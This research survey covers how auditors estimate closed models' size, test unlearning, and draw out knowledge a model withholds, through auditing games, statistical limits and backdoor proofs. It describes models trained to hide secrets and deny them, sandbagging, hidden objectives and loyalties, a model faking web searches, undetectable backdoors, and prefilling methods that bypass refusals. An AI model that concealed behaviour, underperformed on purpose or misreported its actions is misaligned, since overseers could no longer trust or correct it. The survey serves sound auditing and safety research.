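Developers of closed models rarely publish how many parameters (adjustable weights) their models have. Li tries to infer this number from how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, and an arbitrary founding year takes about 9 bits, so a model has to be large to hold many such facts. Because nobody can count all the facts a model holds, Li built a benchmark of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and measured how the score rises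 with size in 93 open models.

Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Li's published estimates correspond to *A* = 0.159 log₁₀ *N* + 0.242, where *A* is accuracy as a fraction and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Li also predicted each open model's size from a fit to the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-5.5 it is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

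A one-point change in percentage accuracy changes a model's estimated size by about 16%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher with reasoning on, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12, although its weights were the same. Refusals lower the estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

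The method's history is another reason for caution. Li's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers reran the code and found two main problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers but never let the score for a level fall below zero, which raised small models' scores and so inflated the estimates for the largest models. Also, 131 of the 1,400 questions seemed ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though the researchers did not much trust that figure either.

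Li replied that 12 reasonable combinations of settings gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper has no penalty for wrong answers and drops 89 questions. Its error figures come from open models, only two of which had more than a trillion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are for the largest closed models.

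The central idea is better supported than the individual estimates. Open models of the same size scored about the same whether they came out in 2023 or 2026, and the LessWrong researchers confirmed this in every check they ran. Better training has therefore not made the calibration out of date, as it would for a test of reasoning. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) describes a more cautious method, which tests how well a model predicts the next token in fragments of popular texts and uses the results to set a lower bound on the model's size or to decide which of two models is larger.

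### Checking that knowledge is gone

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a finished model, for example because it is hazardous or because someone has asked them to delete personal data. Testing this process, called unlearning, starts with finding out what the model holds. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, designed a test for facts about individuals, using more than 5,000 sentence templates that cover 243 kinds of personal detail. For a birthplace, the test compares the log probability of the true town with those of other towns, in several phrasings. It also calibrates the scores, since otherwise a large city might rank high for almost anyone. In tests on 200 people and 15 open models, larger models held more of these facts, and all models held more about people with a greater presence on the web.

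Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model again about the facts it was meant to forget. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that a single greedy answer is a weak test, because repeated sampling can produce answers that greedy decoding doesn't. Even thorough sampling doesn't show whether the method removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise standard for removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a developer has truly removed that fact, the weights should look just as they would have if the year had been 1949. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger use fine-tuning:

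1. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
2. They fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts, which teaches it those facts again.
3. They test it on the remaining fifth, which the fine-tuning did not include.
4. They divide its accuracy by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. The result is the recovery rate.

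Because the facts are independent, fine-tuning on some cannot teach the others. If the model recovers the others anyway, they were still in its weights. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others, considering only unlearning that had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods.

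That figure includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the fine-tuned one scores 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. Corrected for guessing, the fine-tuned model has recovered about 81% of the knowledge.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can reverse unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored performance on hazardous biology questions to about its original level, and that 100 steps were usually enough. Such text is unlikely to have retaught the biology, so the unlearning methods had probably suppressed the knowledge rather than deleted it.

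More recent results are mostly similar. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the attacker tried a wide enough range of rates. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best in ordinary question-answering let models recover the most knowledge after fine-tuning. A developer who chose a method by its question-answering results could therefore end up with one that mainly hides knowledge.

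However, a higher score after fine-tuning does not always mean that a model has recovered removed knowledge. In the TRIAGE experiments, one unlearning method damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Fine-tuning raised its score on the supposedly removed material by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%, so it was mostly repairing the model. To notice this, a tester needs to measure unrelated abilities before and after fine-tuning. Unlearning itself has also improved somewhat. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that consistently reduced how much removed material came back, in comparisons between models that had scored almost the same before the relearning attack.

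If a closed model's developer lets users fine-tune it, an outsider could run the web-text version of this test without hazardous training material. With text-only access, the outsider can ask more questions and take more samples, but cannot tell whether knowledge has been removed or would return after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

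## Finding knowledge a model withholds, and what deeper access adds

If the developer has trained the chatbot to avoid discussing the Tarn Street bridge, asking the question a hundred times may produce a hundred denials, just as it would if the chatbot had never learned about the closure. Researchers use open models to test methods for extracting withheld knowledge. They train a model to use a piece of information without stating it, then try various ways to extract it. Because they know the right answer, they can measure how often each method succeeds.

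### A secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) based their test on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the open model Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, such as "smile" or "dance". The training conversations contained hints about the word but never the word itself, so each model had to infer it. The simulated user in these conversations never guessed correctly, and the models learned to reject every guess, even correct ones.

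The researchers tried three approaches that need only queries. They asked the model for the word, either directly or with elaborate prompts meant to trick it. They also wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret word is") and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Finally, they gave the model's hints to another language model and asked it to guess the word.

Two other methods read the model's activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, here layer 32, to show which words score highest at that stage. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers looked for the features that were most active while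 the model was giving hints.

| Method | Models whose word came out at least once in 10 attempts | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 0% | 0% |
| Elaborate prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling at the start of a conversation | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three rounds of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% | 16.5% |
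| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% | 35% |

With one guess per attempt, the best query methods did much better than either method that reads activations. The 95% figure is the least informative because the hints are meant to let someone guess the word, and a model that withholds a fact about a pathogen need not give any. Prefilling is more widely applicable, but its results depended heavily on the preceding conversation.

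### Three kinds of secret

In October 2025 the same group published a broader comparison, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which used the word game again and added two other secrets. One model received an instruction in Base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits. It followed the instruction, for instance by replying in Polish, but would not reveal it. Another model answered health and lifestyle questions as if the user's gender were known, but denied knowing it when asked.

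The auditor was a small language model that received a single exchange, plus any output from the method being tested. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The table shows the results for direct questions about the secret.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The auditor reads only the model's reply | The baseline for the other methods |
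| Prefilling | The model continues a reply that starts to give the secret away | Over 90% for the instruction and the gender |
| Generating the user's turn | The model continues a half-written message from the user | Over 90% for the instruction and the gender |
| Many examples | The prompt is full of conversations in which an assistant gives secrets away | Little effect |
| Logit lens and a similar method | The auditor sees the words that the activations favour | Better than the baseline, worse than prefilling |
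| Sparse autoencoder | The auditor sees the most active features | Better than the baseline, worse than prefilling |
| Noise | Random changes to the activations disturb the model's replies | Little effect |

Having a chat model write the user's turn can reveal knowledge it withholds as the assistant. The model learns from whole conversations, so it can write either side. Training it to keep a secret mainly changes what it writes as the assistant, so the restriction may not apply when it writes as the user. The researchers had the model decline to name the user's gender, then began the user's next message with words like "Yes, my gender is" and let the model finish it.

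Almost no method worked on the word game when the prompts asked for the word directly. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. This suggests that training had suppressed one English token without removing the knowledge.

The methods that read activations were at a particular disadvantage with direct questions, because a model can refuse to answer without using the hidden knowledge, and its activations may then contain no sign of that knowledge. These methods helped the auditor much more with ordinary prompts, such as a health question whose answer depends on the user's gender. A tester with white-box access should therefore ask questions that require the hidden knowledge rather than ask about it directly.

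An earlier draft of the October paper reported far better results for reading activations in the word game. The researchers then found that they had trained those models on little besides the game, which left an unusually clear trace in the activations. When they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as game material, the advantage disappeared. The same flaw may have inflated the white-box figures from May.

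Prefilling also depends on the choice of opening. The researchers tried ten openings on the gender models, and the success rate ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. Guessing would get 50%, so a tester who chose one of the worse openings would have found no sign of the hidden knowledge. The researchers could pick the best opening because they already knew the models' secrets. Someone testing a commercial model doesn't, and has to try many openings and check each against control questions.

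Not every interface offers prefilling, either. Many chat services accept only complete messages from the user, and Cywiński and colleagues call continuing a half-written user message a non-standard form of access. For a tester who can only send messages and read replies, only the results for direct questions and for many examples apply, and those were poor.

White-box methods have since improved. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer plain questions about them, such as what the secret word is. On the October secrets, the oracle was right 21% of the time in the word game and 59% of the time for the hidden instruction, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier white-box method. It matched or beat the best query method on two of the three secrets but did worse on the instruction. The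 oracle often guesses wrong, though, and doesn't indicate its confidence.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can also reveal a secret. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that looks for tokens whose scores rose during fine-tuning. For a model whose secret word was "smile", these tokens included "selfies", "photographs" and "emojis", although training had suppressed "smile" itself. The method needs scores from both models, which a developer could easily supply but an outsider can rarely get.

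### Facts that commercial developers suppress

Secrets that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied open models from Chinese companies. These models often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge.

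The researchers wrote 90 questions on such subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. They then asked two models from the Qwen family each question ten times under each method, and counted how many of the facts the answers stated or contradicted. Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably:

- **Completing a document.** The tester sends plain text without the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's. In one version, the text presents a censored system's evasive answer, comments that an unbiased system would answer differently, and leaves the model to write that second answer.
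- **Giving examples.** The tester puts 16 truthful answers before the question. They were the model's own answers to unrelated questions.
- **Fine-tuning for honesty.** The tester trains the model on examples of honest behaviour that have nothing to do with the censored subjects.

The strongest methods also worked on much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers. Prefilling was particularly ineffective on a Qwen model that always writes its reasoning before answering. This matters for testing commercial models, many of which now reason by default.

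Giving examples is the most useful of these methods for an outsider, because it works through any text interface. The researchers also showed a censored model its own answers and asked whether they were false. Its verdicts were nearly as accurate as an uncensored model's. A tester with only a text interface can therefore ask a question, start a new conversation, and have the same model check the answer.

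The list of facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so if a fact never appears in a Qwen model's answers, Qwen may be withholding it or may not have learned it. The study shows that censored models know more than they usually state, but not how much they still withhold under the best method.

### Auditing games

In all these experiments, the auditors knew what kind of secret to look for. In an auditing game, they know less. One team trains a model with a hidden property, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

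In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed had only query access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a successful team had both the model's weights and its training data. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from searching the training data, which is outside-the-box access, though the game is often cited as evidence for white-box access. One team's failure also does not show that the objective could not have been found through queries alone.

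*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, with discouraging results for both kinds of access. Auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on a test than they could. The auditors first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using classifiers that read the models' activations. They judged one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three of the others. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they judged two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

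Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out hidden ability than at showing that a model had hidden it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which prompting did not reliably do. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. This may not matter to a safety team that only needs to know what a model can do, since the score after fine-tuning shows that either way. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in models trained to underperform for an experiment than in models that underperform for other reasons.

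Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the model's hidden behaviour.

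| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only queries, and the five tools that worked on activations did worse even where they were most useful, which qualifies the result from Marks and colleagues. One of the 14 behaviours shows why having the model generate the user's turn can be so effective. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages,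 the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

White-box tools did poorly partly because the agent used them badly. Their output was long and noisy, and the agent sometimes saw good evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

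The results also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour, which the averages don't show. When the models had learned it from documents describing it, plain-text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger form of training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these cases a real hidden behaviour would resemble. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would falsely accuse a model without one. False accusations were the auditors' main error in the sandbagging game.

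*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits that use only queries rarely detect a hidden loyalty that affects a model's behaviour only in narrow circumstances.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in 2024, before most of these experiments. They pointed out that auditors can't try every input, and that those who see only the output of a whole system can't examine its filters separately from its model. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Fine-tuning can expose dormant abilities that prompts miss, and training data and internal records help an auditor decide what to test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that safety measures based on behaviour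 are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developer's aims.

The sandbagging game supports the point about fine-tuning. But two papers from November 2026 show that an auditor can answer some questions with little more than queries.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested models that predict whether a stroke patient will die or need care. They trained eight such models on data from a large clinical trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A flawed copy might underestimate the risk for one group of patients, treat a known risk factor as protective, or predict a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times and was not told which had flaws. It had access only to the models' predictions for patients it made up.

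The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, typically in about 16 minutes. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. For two of the models, the auditor was also given the weights, but this hardly improved its description of how the model made predictions.

The auditor also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but very small, and 15% of all the checked reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. An investigator would therefore have to check each report with further queries, which is easy for a model of this kind. When the auditor found the planted flaw, it almost always listed that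 flaw first.

These models were well suited to an audit by queries. Each took only 25 facts about a patient and returned an exact score, so an auditor could look for a jump in risk by varying one imaginary patient's age from 40 to 90 and seeing where the prediction changed abruptly. A chatbot, by contrast, accepts any text, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to detect those kinds found all 24 flaws. No one had trained the models to hide anything. The study is good evidence that queries can find large faults of a known type in a small model that isn't trained to hide them, but much weaker evidence that they can find an unknown secret in a language model.

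### Trading access for queries and computation

Goyal and colleagues measured how well an audit worked as they varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries, and the computing capacity of the auditor's own tool. The tool was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer the audit question. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or log probabilities, then its internal layers one at a time, starting from the output. If two combinations of resources give equally good audits, an auditor who is refused one resource can make up for it with another.

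The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the probe was large enough to use them. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Looking inside a model adds little when an auditor wants to measure a gap in its outputs, because more queries make the estimate more precise. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another. An auditor who submits 50 applicants from each group will estimate the gap of 15 percentage points with a typical error of about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the error falls to about 1 point.

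In the second task, the auditor had to detect when the developer received one input but reported the model's answer to a different one. A bank might do this to hide that its model rejects an applicant, reporting instead the answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. When the auditor saw only the reported decision, the AUC stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made, because an acceptance looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Adding the raw score and all the internal layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69. This access helps because a developer can easily swap one answer for another, but the internal activations also have to match the input that the auditor sent.

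An AUC of 0.69 still leaves many errors, and both tasks used tiny models with five inputs. The researchers also trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar models for which they knew the truth, a collection that an auditor of a real bank would not have. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model would not need the activations, though, because they could compare the copy's answers with the reported ones, as in the audit of model relays.

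The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to detect lies, meaning false answers to questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More labelled conversations didn't fully make up for lacking that layer. The AUC averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer.

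These high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie the probe was trained on and 0.67 for new kinds. For one of the new kinds, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. So an auditor who doesn't know how a model might deceive can't count on white-box access to reveal the deception.

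Casper and colleagues' main claim still holds after these results, because an auditor with white-box access can do everything that queries allow. An auditor who has the weights can also prefill replies, complete plain text and fine-tune the model. The newer studies change the estimate of how much each addition helps with a given question. To measure a property of a model's outputs, an auditor should ask for more queries before asking for the weights. To check whether the developer is reporting the model's real answers, the auditor needs internal evidence or a trusted copy of the model.

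The most effective methods so far for finding withheld knowledge need more access than ordinary chat but less than white-box access. Researchers class prefilling, completing plain text and generating the user's turn as black-box methods, but customers of a closed model often can't use them. A developer could offer these methods, and fine-tuning, to auditors without revealing the model's weights. Casper and colleagues propose going further with "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model, including reading its activations, through an interface that prevents copying.

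## What a search that finds nothing can establish

A search for withheld knowledge can find nothing even when the auditor uses prefilling and fine-tuning as well as ordinary questions. The model may lack the knowledge, or the auditor may have asked the wrong things. The auditor can still use statistics to set an upper limit on how often the model shows a behaviour, but the limit applies only to queries like the ones the auditor sent.

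### The rule of three

Suppose a safety team wants to know how often a chatbot gives out private home addresses. The team draws 3,000 queries at random from last month's traffic, sends them to the chatbot, and gets no addresses. If the true rate is *p* per query, the chance of seeing no addresses in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
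2. Take logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

When 3,000 queries produce no address, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one address in more than 95% of such tests. Even at a rate below this limit, a large service could still produce many addresses.

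| Queries with no hits | 95% upper limit on the rate | Possible cases a day at a million similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same equation gives the number of queries needed to find a behaviour. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 46,000 give a 99% chance.

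The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. A chatbot that never gives out addresses would get the same 0.1% limit from the same test. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are.

What a null result establishes also depends on whether the tester would have noticed a hit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of medical trials to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and the same applies here. If the program that checks the chatbot's answers catches only 80% of addresses, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. A team that tests for 20 behaviours and wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold should use 6/*n* instead of 3/*n* for each.

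Repeating a question does not make the queries independent. If the team asks 30 questions 100 times each, and the chatbot's behaviour depends mainly on the question, then the team has effectively tested only 30 questions. Finding no problems would then show only that the share of problem questions is likely below about 10%.

The limit holds only for the distribution of queries that the team tested, so it does not cover users who write in another language next month. It also applies only to how often the chatbot discloses addresses, not to how many it has memorized. The model might complete a page of an old phone directory if given the first half, but if nobody tried that last month, the team's sample would contain no such query.

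### Two models that differ only on rare inputs

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines how wrong a test can be when real use differs from the test queries. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers. A trigger can be an ordinary condition, such as snow, as well as a secret password. In one example, a self-driving car's test data contains very little snow, but its owner drives only in a snowy region.

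Let ε be the share of test queries that are triggers and δ the larger share in real use. Let *L* be the extra harm that the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a passive tester, who draws *m* queries at random from the test distribution, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each query has a probability of at most ε of being a trigger, so the chance that all *m* queries miss is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
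2. If they all miss, the two models give the same answers, and the tester has no basis for giving them different risk estimates.
3. The true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so a shared estimate must be wrong by at least half of that for one of the models.
4. The proof gives away another factor of two, and concludes that the expected error for at least one model is no less than (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger rate is 1 in 10,000 in testing and 1 in 10 in real use, and *L* is 1, a tester who sends 3,000 queries has a 74% chance of missing every trigger. The bound is then 0.025 × 0.74, or about 0.019, so however the tester analyses the answers, the risk estimate will be off by an average of at least about 1.9 percentage points for one of the two models. If the test finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harm, but the unsafe model does harm in 10% of real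 uses. The limit is still correct for the test queries, on which the unsafe model's rate is 0.01%.

An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so earlier misses don't help the tester find them. The chance of hitting a trigger in *m* queries is then at most *m*ε, and the expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − *m*ε). With the same numbers, that is only about 0.002 percentage points. The bound is so much smaller because random scattering makes triggers as rare in real use as in testing. It therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would miss a harm that occurs in a tenth of real uses.

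Choosing queries adaptively helps a great deal when some answers predict others. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured how much better a hate-speech classifier ranked comments about one social group than about another. They fitted two models to the answers so far, one with the largest gap those answers allowed and one with the smallest, and then queried the comments on which the two models disagreed most. This method reached an average error of 0.02 with 144 queries, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. On biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, it needed about a fifth as many queries. The method would not help find randomly scattered triggers, because they have no pattern to learn.

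Srivastava uses cryptography to show that triggers can be common in real use and still escape an adaptive tester. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Someone who holds the secret could make every real input a trigger, while a tester without it could do no better than guess which model is safe. The proof requires that such functions exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also requires that the tester cannot compute the function and that whoever supplies the real inputs knows the secret, conditions that fit sabotage rather than an accident of training.

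Srivastava's result for white-box access looks more favourable, but the advantage comes from having inputs from real use, not from access to the weights. The white-box tester has a probe that reads the model's internal state and flags triggers. If the probe catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs, the tester can estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, using about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many test queries. In the proof, the black-box tester has no inputs from real use. With about 740 of them, that tester could reach the same precision by averaging the harm in the model's answers. The white-box tester must also know the probe's error rates, which are difficult to measure without known triggers.

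### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

An earlier proof covers deliberate sabotage by whoever trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the key change a decision by slightly altering the application.

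Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ, even with query access to both. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. For some simple training methods, they also prove that no feasible test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even given the complete model and its training data. This second result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it doesn't extend to the way developers train large language models.

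A saboteur who can only tamper with training examples has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. If training on those labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

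Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was one that such training cannot learn, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, so the backdoor didn't work.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and a tester whose search has found nothing has none. With access to the weights, an existing search method could supply usable examples for simple triggers, but it mostly failed when a trigger required ten separate strings to appear together.

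### Whether ordinary training produces such models

Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs construct worst cases and do not imply that typical models contain hidden triggers. Ordinary models do have rare failures, though. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

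An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. Over so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests by mistake alone. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

These failures came from chance in sampling, not hidden triggers. A behaviour called calculator hacking is closer to a trigger that nobody designed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In GPT-5.4, this happened in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. A test on 3,000 random conversations would have missed it about 35% of the time.

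Ordinary training produces rare behaviour that depends on context, but nothing here suggests that it produces behaviour as perfectly hidden as in Srivastava's proofs, where the unsafe model shows no sign of danger until a trigger appears. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, found that many requests had a small but measurable chance of a harmful answer, which a tester can extrapolate from.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

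Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest, and extend the trend in these to larger numbers of queries. If the trend holds, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

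In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 queries would then have good reason to expect some in a large deployment.

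Jones and colleagues tried this on requests to Claude models for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the model's probability for one specific text. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, but that experiment needed about a million samples. All the forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution.

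Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If a tenth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that size with 500 samples. But the method requires access to the model's internals. Even an innocuous rewording of a request could also change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

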